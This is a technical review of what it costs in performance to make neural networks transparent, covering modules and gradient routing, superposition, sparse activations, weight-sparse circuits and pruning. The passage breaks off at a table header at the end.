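A designer can avoid the duplication by adding a common module that every task uses. One module of 80 features and 20 modules of 20 features again total 480 features. Someone studying a single task still has only 100 features to understand, but a change to the common module affects all 20 tasks. A common module doesn't help with every kind of overlap. If each feature is useful to exactly two tasks, a shared network needs 1,000 features and separate modules need 2,000, but no feature belongs in a module that every task uses.

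### Learning common features from less data

Sharing can also reduce estimation error, because every task's examples help to train the common features. Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, study T tasks with n examples each. Every task uses the same representation h, which turns the input into K features, and has its own predictor f on top, so the prediction for task t is f_t(h(x)). They prove a limit on how far the average error can exceed that of the best model of this form. For typical classes of models, the limit has the form

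A/√(nT) + B/√n + √(8·ln(4/δ)/(nT)).

The first term is the error from learning the representation, and A depends on how complicated the representation can be. The second is the error from learning the separate predictors. The third reflects the small probability δ that the guarantee fails, and usually matters little. Adding tasks shrinks the first term, but only more examples per task can shrink the second.

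A separate module learns its representation from only its own n examples, so its first term stays at A/√n however many other tasks there are. With 20 tasks, sharing makes that term about 4.5 (√20) times smaller. Separation should therefore hurt performance most when each task has few examples and needs complicated features.

This benefit depends on one representation suiting all the tasks. The theorem compares the learned model with the best model with a shared representation, and if the tasks need different features, even that best model may perform poorly. Sharing then lowers estimation error but raises approximation error.

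Maurer and colleagues also describe when sharing features offers little advantage. If the data vary equally in d directions and the tasks need only K linear features, then with very many tasks the error bound is √(K/d) times the usual bound for learning each task alone. The ratio is a tenth for K = 10 and d = 1,000, but the bound barely improves when K is close to d. For one simple type of classification, their proof of an advantage requires far more than K²d tasks, and K²d is 100,000 in this example. Real networks may benefit with far fewer tasks, since this condition comes from a worst-case bound.

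### Interference

Shared features also have a disadvantage that separate modules avoid. Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, trained networks for a simulated drone flying over an ocean. The drone received a GPS position and a camera image, and could report a location or name an object. Each of the four pairings of an input with an output was a task. Two tasks could run at once if they used different inputs and different outputs, such as reporting a location from the GPS position while naming an object in the camera image.

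The researchers set the percentage of hidden units that the tasks shared. With more overlap, the networks learned faster but were less accurate when they ran two tasks together. Accuracy fell because the shared units for the GPS position and those for the image connect to both outputs, so when both outputs are active, each receives signals from the wrong input as well as the right one. Some interference remained even when the tasks shared no hidden units.

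Training the networks to run two tasks together had the opposite effect. They learned more slowly, and the tasks' internal representations became less alike, especially in later layers. Noisy inputs seemed to make sharing representations more valuable, perhaps because pooled experience helps more when each example is less informative. According to *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020), the best balance between fast learning and simultaneous processing depends on what the environment demands.

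Separate modules may therefore improve performance in a system that has to do several things at once. A language model normally predicts one token at a time, so this kind of interference probably affects it less. Its tasks can still interfere with each other during training, when text from different domains requires conflicting changes to the same weights.

Meng, Tang and Wong (2026), in *CORTEX*, try to reduce such conflicts without separating everything. Their method divides each weight matrix into groups and compares how training on each domain would change each group. Groups that the domains would change in similar ways go mostly to a shared module, and groups that matter mainly to one domain go mostly to that domain's module. A model with 160 million parameters built this way was trained on six artificial tasks, such as copying, reversing and adding, and gave exactly correct answers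 more often than an ordinary network on all six.

Without the shared module, exactly correct answers fell from 97.6% to 95.6%, so the error rate nearly doubled. The other modules also became less specialised, perhaps because they had to hold common features too. Assigning groups to modules at random was much worse, raising the loss from 0.07 to 0.41. However, the constraint is mild, because it controls how strongly each domain updates each group but still lets the whole network take part in every prediction. It adds transparency mainly by showing which weights matter most to which domain.

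### Measuring what tasks share

In computer vision, researchers usually measure task affinity, which is how much learning one task helps with another. Researchers rarely count shared features directly. For *Taskonomy* (2018), Zamir and colleagues collected images of indoor scenes with labels for 26 tasks. *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* (2019) reports that they trained a separate network for each task and then tested how well its features transferred to the others. The 2019 paper proposes a measure that needs less computation because it compares the features of the trained networks directly, with no further training.

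Good transfer between two tasks doesn't guarantee that they will train well together. *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (Standley et al., 2019) found notable differences between how well tasks transfer and how well they train together. A 2020 survey, *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, reports that the study found no correlation between the two. One possible reason is that *Taskonomy* compared the high-level features of finished networks, while tasks that train together can share structure at every layer. The survey also reports that networks trained on the task groups Standley and colleagues selected consistently outperformed single-task networks.

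Newer methods estimate affinity during training. *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026) measures at each step whether an update for one task moves the weights in a direction that also lowers another task's loss, divides the result by that loss, and averages over training. Larger groups of tasks are usually scored by averaging their pairwise scores, which is too simple according to the paper. For example, if two tasks each help a third by training the same edge detector, training on both helps little more than training on one.

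Affinity scores are therefore an imperfect guide to how much separate modules would reduce performance. A low score may mean that two tasks need different features, or that they need the same features but conflict during training. Separate modules would have to duplicate features only in the second case.

Studies of individual neurons in language models come closer to measuring overlap. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, examined three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They called a neuron strongly selective if more than 60% of its activity across four domains came from one of them. When the domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, 0.65% to 1.14% of neurons were strongly selective. When the domains were four groups of academic subjects, none of the 939,008 neurons were, although a simple classifier could identify the subject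 from the models' activity more than 85% of the time.

Armstrong and colleagues then switched off the 2% of neurons most selective for each domain and subtracted the effect of switching off the same number of random neurons. The average damage to the target domain was at least 37 times the damage to the others for languages and code, but at most 2.4 times for academic subjects. They suggest that a domain acquires its own neurons when its text consists of different tokens, whereas questions about biology and physics use much the same English and so train much the same weights.

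Some overlaps between tasks are less obvious. Switching off the code neurons reduced accuracy on math word problems in English by 16 to 24 percentage points more than switching off random neurons did. Switching off the Spanish neurons had little or no effect on these problems. A developer who put code in a separate module might therefore have to duplicate features that mathematics also uses.

A model can still learn separate parameters for different academic subjects if its architecture provides a place for them. *LoKiFormer* (2026) gives a language model distinct slots for knowledge. Removing a slot mainly affected one subject, and in one case reduced performance on algebra by 31.8%. The effects also spread to related subjects, such as from politics to history, which suggests that these subjects share features.

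### What it costs to confine knowledge

Several groups have trained language models so that knowledge of a chosen domain stays in chosen parameters. Most use some form of gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In ordinary training, every example can change every parameter. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, depending on the example, so that text about biology might change only the parameters chosen for biology.

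Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, applied selective gradient masking to a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. A relaxed version reserved 256 units and let biology articles also change the token embeddings and part of each layer's output weights.

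*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) introduces GRAM, a design with a large core that is always active and a small module for each confined domain. The paper compares GRAM with DEMix, an earlier design that has equally sized modules and no large core. The models in this comparison had about 26 million parameters and were trained on children's stories, with four of the 48 story topics confined to modules.

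Both groups converted losses to compute by estimating what fraction of an ordinary model's training compute would be enough to reach the same loss. The multiplier below is the reciprocal of that fraction, which assumes that the fraction stays constant with scale.

| Design | Text tested | Module for the confined domain | Share of ordinary model's compute | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
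| Gradient masking, strict | Biology | In place | 15% | 6.7 |
| Gradient masking, strict | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Removed | 62% | 1.6 |
| Gradient masking, strict | General topics | Removed | 95% | 1.05 |
| Gradient masking, relaxed | Biology | In place | 70% | 1.4 |
| Gradient masking, relaxed | Medicine, chemistry, environment | In place | 97% | 1.03 |
| Gradient masking, relaxed | General topics | In place | 101% | 0.99 |
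| GRAM | Confined story topics | In place | 95% | 1.05 |
| GRAM | Other story topics | Averaged over both | 94% | 1.07 |
| DEMix | Confined story topics | In place | 18% | 5.5 |
| DEMix | Other story topics | – | 25% | 4.0 |

Strict masking hurt performance most on biology, the confined domain. When training on biology articles, the model could use the rest of the network but not change it, so it had to learn anything new in them with only a few units. Relaxing the masking reduced the multiplier from 6.7 to 1.4. The relaxed version had both more units and more shared weights, so the comparison doesn't show which helped more.

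The second and third rows show a larger loss on topics close to biology, such as medicine, than on distant ones, such as history, but Shilov and colleagues measured both losses after removing the biology units. A model that had never seen the biology articles did only 7% worse on the related topics, so the missing articles can't explain most of the 38% loss. More likely, training on medicine and chemistry articles, most of which could change any weight, had stored some of their knowledge in the biology units. In another of the researchers' experiments, unlabelled text from a confined domain mostly changed that domain's units, which supports this explanation. The 38% is therefore better evidence of the performance lost by removing a module than of the performance lost by having one.

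The comparison between GRAM and DEMix fits the idea that separate modules perform worse when each has to learn the same features. All the stories use the same simple English, and Roland and colleagues argue that without a common core, each DEMix module had to relearn basic language from limited data. This may not fully explain the result, because DEMix also did badly on the 44 unconfined topics, which supplied most of the text. With a common core, adding modules did little harm. As the number of confined topics rose from 4 to 20, with their combined share of the text held fixed, scores on both confined and other topics continued to match those of an ordinary model trained with roughly 90% of the compute.

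Roland and colleagues also varied how often text from a confined topic could change the core. When it never could, the model with the right module in place matched an ordinary model trained with 88% of the compute. When it always could, the figure rose to 104%, but the cost disappeared because knowledge of the confined topics spread into the core. The score on a topic with its module removed rose from 69% to 89%, so the module no longer contained most of what the model knew about that topic.

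Details of training can matter as much as overlap. In a test with 200 million parameters, GRAM's score on confined domains rose from 75% to 111% when each weight update combined small batches from different domains without letting their gradients mix in the wrong modules. The domains were the same in both runs, so overlap can't explain the difference. An ordinary network also improved from 76% to 100% when its updates combined domains, so much of the apparent loss did not come from confinement. Each figure comes from a single run.

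Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, give a larger-scale example, with models of up to 37 billion parameters. They trained experts separately on seven kinds of data, including news, code and mathematics, then combined them in a mixture of experts. Each expert trained alongside the same frozen public model. The combined model scored 41% higher than the public model, averaged over 31 tasks, and also outperformed an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data with the same compute. The frozen model supplies common features, so the experts don't have to learn them from scratch, but each expert starts as a copy of the public model's feed-forward layers, so the design still duplicates parameters. The average score also doesn't show whether experts with more in common lost more by training apart.

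The result was less favourable in one case where the overlap was almost complete. Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, used gradient masking to confine repeated passages to one set of neurons and all other text to another. The model was worse than an ordinary one before they removed any neurons. Both kinds of text need the same grammar and vocabulary, so the model may have done worse because it had to learn them twice, but the study did not compare this split with one between less similar kinds of text.

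None of these studies directly tests whether confinement hurts performance more as overlap increases. They differ in model size, module size, the amount of confined text and whether the researchers removed the module before measuring. A direct test would confine several domains one at a time, using the same amount of text and module size for each, and measure the loss with every module in place. If overlap matters, confining code should hurt a model's performance on mathematics more than confining Spanish does.

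## How many features does the task need, and how often is each active?

Separate modules make a network larger because they duplicate features. A network without modules may also have to grow if each unit can represent only one feature, because an ordinary layer often represents more features than it has units (superposition). If the layer doesn't grow, it has to leave some features out.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with colours. Suppose a layer describes each colour with two numbers. If one number measures red and the other blue, the layer can't represent green. But it can represent all three colours if they are instead arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Every mixture of two colours then has its own point in the plane. Mixtures of all three are ambiguous. For example, a medium salmon lands on the same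 point as a dark red. Three features therefore fit in two dimensions if at most two are active at once.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a unit can respond to several features because of either superposition or a rotated code. Undoing the rotation loses no information, so a network limited to one feature per unit has to discard features only when there are more features than units.

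### Why rare features share dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of feature values and then recover it. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. From the list x, the network computes

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where h has fewer entries than x. Training minimises the squared errors, weighted by the importance of each feature.

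With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features when each was active less often. When the features were always active, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and did not store the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

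Storing another feature lowers the loss, but if its direction overlaps with others, reading one feature also picks up part of any active feature that overlaps with it. This interference does little harm when features are rarely active together, and ReLU removes the negative part.

The simplest case is two equally important features in one dimension, each active with probability p. If the features can't share the dimension, the network stores one and always outputs the average for the other, which gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. If they can share it, the network can store x₁ − x₂, where a positive number represents the first feature and a negative number the second. This produces errors only when both features are active, and the expected squared error is p²/3. Sharing gives a lower error when p is below 4/7.

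| Probability that a feature is active | Error without sharing | Error with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.098 | 0.270 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

When each feature is active with probability p = 0.9, forbidding superposition does not increase the error, because superposition would only make the network worse. At p = 0.01, forbidding it makes the error about 100 times larger. Forbidding superposition should therefore add little error if the network has room to represent each feature separately, or if the features are often active. A small network can still handle frequent features poorly, but it would do so without the constraint too.

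The number of features active at once also matters. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the active features in a layer with d dimensions and n features can usually be identified if at most on the order of d/log n are active at once. The limit falls to the order of √d if identification must work for every combination of active features. With 4,096 dimensions and a million features, those limits are roughly 300 and 64, ignoring constants.

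### The long tail of language

Dropping one rare feature adds little error, only about 0.003 in the example with p = 0.01. But language has many rare features, and dropping many of them can add a large error in total.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) extends the toy model to features that differ in frequency. Without superposition, the loss is proportional to the summed frequencies of the features the model leaves out. The paper applies this to language models by treating each token as a feature. Token frequencies roughly follow a power law, with the hundredth most common token occurring about a hundredth as often as the most common.

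Suppose there are 50,000 tokens and a layer has 4,000 dimensions, each representing one token. The tokens left out would make up about 22% of the text. Doubling the width would reduce that share only to 16%, and cutting it in half would take about 14,100 dimensions. With superposition, the layer can represent every token, and the loss comes from overlaps between their directions. The average squared overlap is about 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions, so doubling the width halves the loss from overlap.

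Liu and colleagues tested this prediction on four families of open language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depended on width, d, fell as d^(−0.91), close to the predicted d^(−1). The token directions in each model's output layer also overlapped about as much as expected. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models already rely heavily on superposition.

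If so, forbidding superposition would make loss fall more slowly with width, and the compute multiplier would grow with scale. That would be worse than a fixed offset like the one Guide Labs reports for its concept layer. The evidence is indirect, though. Part of the loss comes from a model's depth, and Liu and colleagues can't separate that part from the effect of width. They also cite another theory in which loss falls as 1/d because many parts of the network do the same task and their errors average out. They think this theory applies mainly to networks with excess capacity.

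A forum post, *Interpretability isn't Free*, argues that adding units can never eliminate superposition, because a network can always reduce its loss slightly by making finer distinctions, so there is no natural limit to the number of useful concepts. The argument is informal, and a designer could accept the higher loss from leaving out the rarest features. But there are enough rare features to make that increase substantial. Researchers have identified about twelve million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, and thought the full number was probably still orders of magnitude higher.

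### Units are scarce, or parameters are

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. For example, it might combine "written in French" with "about cooking" to detect a French recipe. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies how large a network must be to compute many such combinations at once. The features are yes/no, and each new one is active only if two chosen inputs are both active.

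The lower limit on the network's size comes from counting the bits needed to specify its features. A million inputs form about 500 billion pairs, so it takes about 39 bits to specify which pair a new feature depends on. A million new features need 39 million bits, which the network's weights have to store. If each weight holds one bit, a square weight matrix needs about 6,200 units on each side. In general, computing F features takes at least on the order of F·log F parameters and √(F·log F) units. Adler and Shavit prove that the limits have the same form even if the network makes mistakes on some inputs.

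They also describe a network that comes close to these limits. It assigns each new feature a random group of units and sends both of the feature's inputs to that group. The units add the inputs and subtract 1, so a signal remains only if both inputs are active. The groups overlap, which creates some noise that later steps average out and remove.

A network without superposition would need a million units for the same task, over 100 times as many, but each would need only two connections. Recording each connection's source takes about 20 bits, for a total of 40 million bits, which is almost exactly the minimum. Because the lower limit on parameters applies with or without superposition, using far fewer units barely reduces the information needed to describe the network.

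How much performance we lose by forbidding superposition therefore depends on which resource is scarce. If a chip has to store and multiply the whole matrix, a million units on each side means a trillion weights, about 26,000 times as many as the smaller network needs. If the chip could handle only the two million nonzero connections, the larger network would need little extra storage or computation. Present chips are much closer to the first case, which is also one reason weight sparsity is so inefficient.

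These results assume that only a few features are active at once. In Adler and Shavit's design, the number of units grows roughly in proportion to v·2^v, where v is the number of active inputs, though they haven't shown that every design must grow this quickly. Features in real language models also take graded values, so the figures are useful for estimating how size grows with the number of features but don't reliably predict the size of any particular model.

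### How SoLU let features bypass the constraint

An early attempt to discourage superposition in language models came from the AI company Anthropic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual response curve in feed-forward layers with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives most of the total to the largest numbers. Activity concentrated in one unit therefore keeps most of its size, while activity spread over many units shrinks. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) stays almost the same, but (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

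With this change alone, models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, so they needed about 1.4 to 2 times as many parameters for the same performance. Larger models lost more, as expected if they relied on more features in superposition.

Adding a normalisation step after SoLU removed the performance loss. Models of up to 50 billion parameters then performed as well as ordinary models within about 5% of their size. However, normalisation rescales a layer's activity to a standard size, so it can enlarge features that SoLU shrank because they were spread over many units. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this allowed superposition to persist despite SoLU.

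Their transparency proxy could easily miss this. Evaluators spent a minute or two looking at the passages that activated each unit most strongly, and judged whether they had a common theme. Features hidden in weak activity therefore had little effect on the ratings. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of units with a clear theme rose from about 35% to 60%. With 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%. Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about the proxy.

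### Eight active units at a time

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) blocks this route by keeping only the K most active units in each feed-forward layer at each token, where K is small, and setting the rest to exactly zero. Its models have five layers and were trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4.

They trained 35 models, with seven layer widths and five settings of K, one of which imposed no limit. If M is the number of units in a feed-forward layer divided by 256, the loss approximately follows

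L = 1.70 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015).

Reducing K from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, or about 1.03. To compensate, the layer has to be 8^(0.015/0.038), or about 2.3, times as wide.

This is the penalty for making a sparse model sparser, and the penalty relative to an unconstrained model is larger. The main sparse model has 8,192 units per layer and keeps eight active. A dense model reached the same loss with 1,024 units per layer, so the sparse one needed eight times the width. Keeping only eight units active also saves little computation, because each layer must calculate all 8,192 values to find the eight largest. Even if a chip then skips the idle units, the layer does about four times as many multiplications as the dense one.

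In return, the units became much easier to describe. A language model wrote a description of what activated each of 100 units, then used it to predict whether the unit would be active on new passages. The sparse model scored 0.866 and the dense model of equal loss scored 0.605. Guessing would score 0.5. A dense model with the same width as the sparse one scored 0.667, so most of the improvement came from sparsity rather than the extra units.

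Another experiment shows that the dense layers instead combine many sparse units in each of their own units. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 units to imitate one of the sparse layers. It reproduced the output with an error of about 8% of the variance, and each of its units drew mainly on about 150 sparse units. One dense unit combined four unrelated sparse units, including one that promoted words for body parts and one that promoted expressions of time.

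Under the constraint, a reader can see which units are active, but superposition remains in other parts of the model. The layers pass information through a list of only 256 numbers, and thousands of units in each layer add their output to it, so the directions they use must overlap. The constraint also doesn't apply to the attention layers.

Ordinary models may also be more transparent than this comparison suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that an ordinary language model's computation can be described as sparsely with its feed-forward units as with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a trained model's activity into features. But a description that uses few units is readable only if those units have clear meanings, and few units in the dense story models seem to have them.

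### Do simple stories explain the low price?

Children's stories probably need fewer features than general text. Korznikov and colleagues say their units respond to surface grammar, the states of characters and simple storytelling conventions. Features for abstract reasoning and knowledge of the world are beyond models of this size. By their fitted law, making the feed-forward layers 64 times as wide lowers the loss by only 15%, as one would expect if the most useful features already fit in a narrow layer. But the 256 numbers that connect the layers could also be limiting the benefit of extra units.

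The stories are also predictable, which may reduce the number of features needed at once. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) reports that fewer units were active in a different kind of language model when the input was easier to predict. That result comes from a single artificial task, but if it holds more widely, a limit of eight active units would hurt performance less on children's stories than on legal contracts.

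The stories still need a fair number of features. When Korznikov and colleagues doubled the width of their main model to 16,384 units per layer, the share of dead units rose from 3.5% to 22.9%, but over 12,000 units per layer remained in use and the loss continued to fall. The dead units may mean that the model was running out of useful features to learn, or that training failed to put them to use.

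*TopK Language Models* (2025) gives some reason to expect a modest performance loss in other designs. It applies the same kind of limit to selected layers and reports good performance at high sparsity with a moderate increase in model size. Tightening the limit gradually during training greatly improved convergence, so part of the loss under a fixed limit may come from training. But the other layers remain dense, so features can still share dimensions there.

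The simplicity of the stories therefore probably explains part of the low overhead, and the choice of comparison explains another part. Broader text has a longer tail of rare features, so it would probably require more than a 2.3-fold increase in width. SoLU without normalisation hurt larger models more, which is consistent with this.

### A sparse layer for images and captions

Sparsity can have little effect on performance even when the data are varied. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2.2 billion images with captions and found almost no loss in classification. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, that learn to produce similar lists of numbers for an image and its caption. In the final layer, Qin and colleagues replaced negative numbers with zero and lengthened the list from 768 numbers to 55,296. In the better of their two sparse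 models, only about 365 of these numbers (0.66%) were active at once.

In smaller experiments, removing negative numbers without also lengthening the list reduced accuracy. Keeping only the 512 largest numbers gave much worse results than letting sparsity develop gradually. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the full-size models.

| Test | Dense | 0.66% active | 0.47% active |
|---|---|---|---|
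| General image classification | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Fine-grained classification | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| Classifying a marked object | 53.3 | 55.5 | 56.0 |
| Finding the image for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| Finding the caption for an image | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

Sparsity did no harm when the model had to identify one thing, but it made the model worse at matching images with captions, and the sparser model's performance fell further. Qin and colleagues suggest that the sparse models concentrate on the main subject of an image, while the captions in this test usually mention several. That fits the theory, because describing several subjects requires more active features at once. However, the researchers controlled sparsity by limiting how sharply the model could distinguish matching pairs from mismatched ones during training, which may itself have reduced the matching scores.

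The longer final layer added 14% to the image network's parameters, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether the classification gains came from those parameters or from sparsity. All the earlier layers also remained dense, so the network could still compute with features in superposition and separate them only at the end.

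## Which abilities suffer when most of a network is removed or left idle?

A network with few active units can still have billions of connections. Removing most of those connections, or leaving most of them idle on any one input, is a more drastic restriction. It harms some abilities far more than others, depending on whether a task requires stored facts, information in the prompt, or many steps of reasoning.

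### Training with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers that start dense and lose most of their connections over the first half of training. After every update, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return only if a single update makes it larger than one of the kept weights, which may be one reason the procedure is poor at finding good patterns of connections.

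Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code written by other language models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. They then devised 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must choose whether to close a list with one bracket or two. In a third, it must follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable holds a set and "+=" if it holds a string.

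For each task, a pruning procedure looks for the smallest set of nodes, called a circuit, that can do the task by itself. A node is a single unit, or a single number that a layer reads or writes. The procedure freezes every node outside the circuit at its average activity. The circuit passes if its loss is at most 0.15 nats, which is like giving the right token a probability of 86%. The 16-fold difference between sparse and dense models is in the number of connections in the circuit, which is used as a proxy for transparency.

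Widening a sparse model without adding connections improved both its loss and the proxy. Each unit then has fewer connections, but the network has more possible patterns of connections. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, the position of each nonzero weight can alone carry about 11 bits of information. More training text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

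Part of the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute arises because chips handle scattered zeros inefficiently. Some Nvidia chips can skip zeros if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but this at most doubles their speed, and the gain in the OpenAI tests was usually smaller. When fewer than 1% of the weights remain, the chip's slower general-purpose circuits work better. These hardware limits are the same for every task, so what the sparse models learn and fail to learn is better evidence of which tasks suffer.

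### From closing quotes to tracking variables

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer turns the opening quotation mark into two signals. One is active for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. The circuit's four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

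The circuit for nested lists is less tidy. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and another checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The components in this description have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components the researchers left out have another 1,217. Even so, the description was good enough to predict mistakes. The average falls in a long list, which should make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

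On a version of the task with sets and strings, Gao and colleagues explained only part of the computation. The model copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value, and later uses the name to find that place. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, says that circuits for more complicated behaviour are harder to explain completely. The same constraint therefore provides less transparency on harder tasks. Gao and colleagues chose these three circuits because they looked simple, and each took about a day to interpret.

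Sparse and dense models have high loss on largely the same tokens. Their losses on individual tokens correlate about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different random seeds. This suggests that weight sparsity makes a model generally worse instead of removing one particular ability. But the correlation could still be strong if sparsity caused a moderate extra loss on some tokens, such as the names of rarely used functions.

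A more direct experiment also suggests that sparse and dense models compute in similar ways. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with maps that translate each model's activity into the other's. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one, then translated that change into the dense model's activity. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar intervention on another task had a weaker effect.

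The 20 tasks are a weak test of stored knowledge, because the answer nearly always depends on code the model has just read. The models also have a dense table of token pairs, so the sparse weights do not have to store common pairs. Gao and colleagues hope eventually to interpret a whole model at the level of GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could answer many factual questions. The effect of weight sparsity on recall would matter much more for such a model.

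### Do the circuits show what the model does?

A small circuit can mislead if the full model works differently. Pruning selects any set of nodes that gives the right answers once everything else is frozen, and a 2026 replication with models trained on simple stories found circuits that the models almost certainly don't use. One test used a nonsense task in which the "right" next word was "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after a clause about a woman. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The circuit for the sensible version, with "he" and "she", had about 10 nodes.

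In another test, the circuit had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people. The examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people were the same sex, so it can't have relied on this shortcut. Many of the pruned circuits got nearly all of those cases wrong.

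The replication replaced the activity of removed nodes with zero instead of their average. This finds smaller but probably less faithful circuits, so the OpenAI circuits may be better than these examples suggest. Gao and colleagues had checked that deleting a circuit ruins performance on its task. They had also warned that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, in which setting a supposedly irrelevant node to any realistic value should leave the answer unchanged. One reply to the replication proposed removing random or adversarially chosen sets of nodes, so that a circuit can't succeed only because errors happen to cancel.

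Conclusions about circuits also depend on how researchers compare them. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step in short formal proofs, with up to 90% of the weights held at zero. When they compared the most important attention heads in a dense model and a 75% sparse one, the circuits looked similar. But many heads had equal scores, and when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. Comparing connections instead of heads gave low overlap, sometimes close to chance.

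Sheng and Fu also found that training on more varied formats of the same proofs reduced accuracy, especially at 75% sparsity, so a sparse network may be less able to handle variation in how a problem is written. Proofs that combined several rules used components outside the circuits for the single rules. When Sheng and Fu removed those components from sparse models, accuracy fell on the combined proofs but changed much less on the single rules. Knowing how a model does each part of a task may therefore not be enough to explain how it combines them.

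A study that doesn't use circuits provides better evidence that weight sparsity improves transparency. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". For a rule to pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else could undo at most 25%. Rules that applied to more than half the text did not count.

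The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights with a successful rule. The last column counts only weights whose rule succeeds reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Weights held at zero | Success on one new sample | Reliable success on ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | about 99% | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | about 98% | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | none | 9.0 | 1.5 |
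| Dense, general text | none | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The models ranked in the same order whichever language model wrote the rules, although the percentages changed by up to about 30 points. Weight sparsity therefore seems to make a network easier to read, but circuit size is a poor measure of how much easier.

Most nonzero weights still have no reliable rule. The successful rules usually concern a single token or its neighbour, and none covers a condition such as being inside an open string. This is partly because the rules can't easily express such conditions or the meaning of a word, so the true share of readable weights may be higher. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

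### Deleting weights from a finished model

Pruning can also make a finished model smaller. Developers use it to save memory and computation, usually with no interest in transparency, but it shows which abilities need the most weights. The methods in these studies typically treat each layer separately. They run the model on some calibration text, record the layer's inputs X, and look for a sparser version Ŵ of its weights W that minimises

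‖WX − ŴX‖²,

the squared change in the layer's output. Most of the studies do no further training, so the model has no chance to reorganise itself around the missing weights.

Jin, Clement and colleagues (*The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, 2023) pruned four models with 13 to 33 billion parameters and compared tasks that rely to different degrees on stored facts. Some questions had no supporting text, while others came with a passage that contained the answer. In one set of these, the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. In another task, the model had to use examples in the prompt to learn a simple rule for sorting points into two classes. The table shows how much of the network the researchers could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

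| Task | Source of the answer | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|
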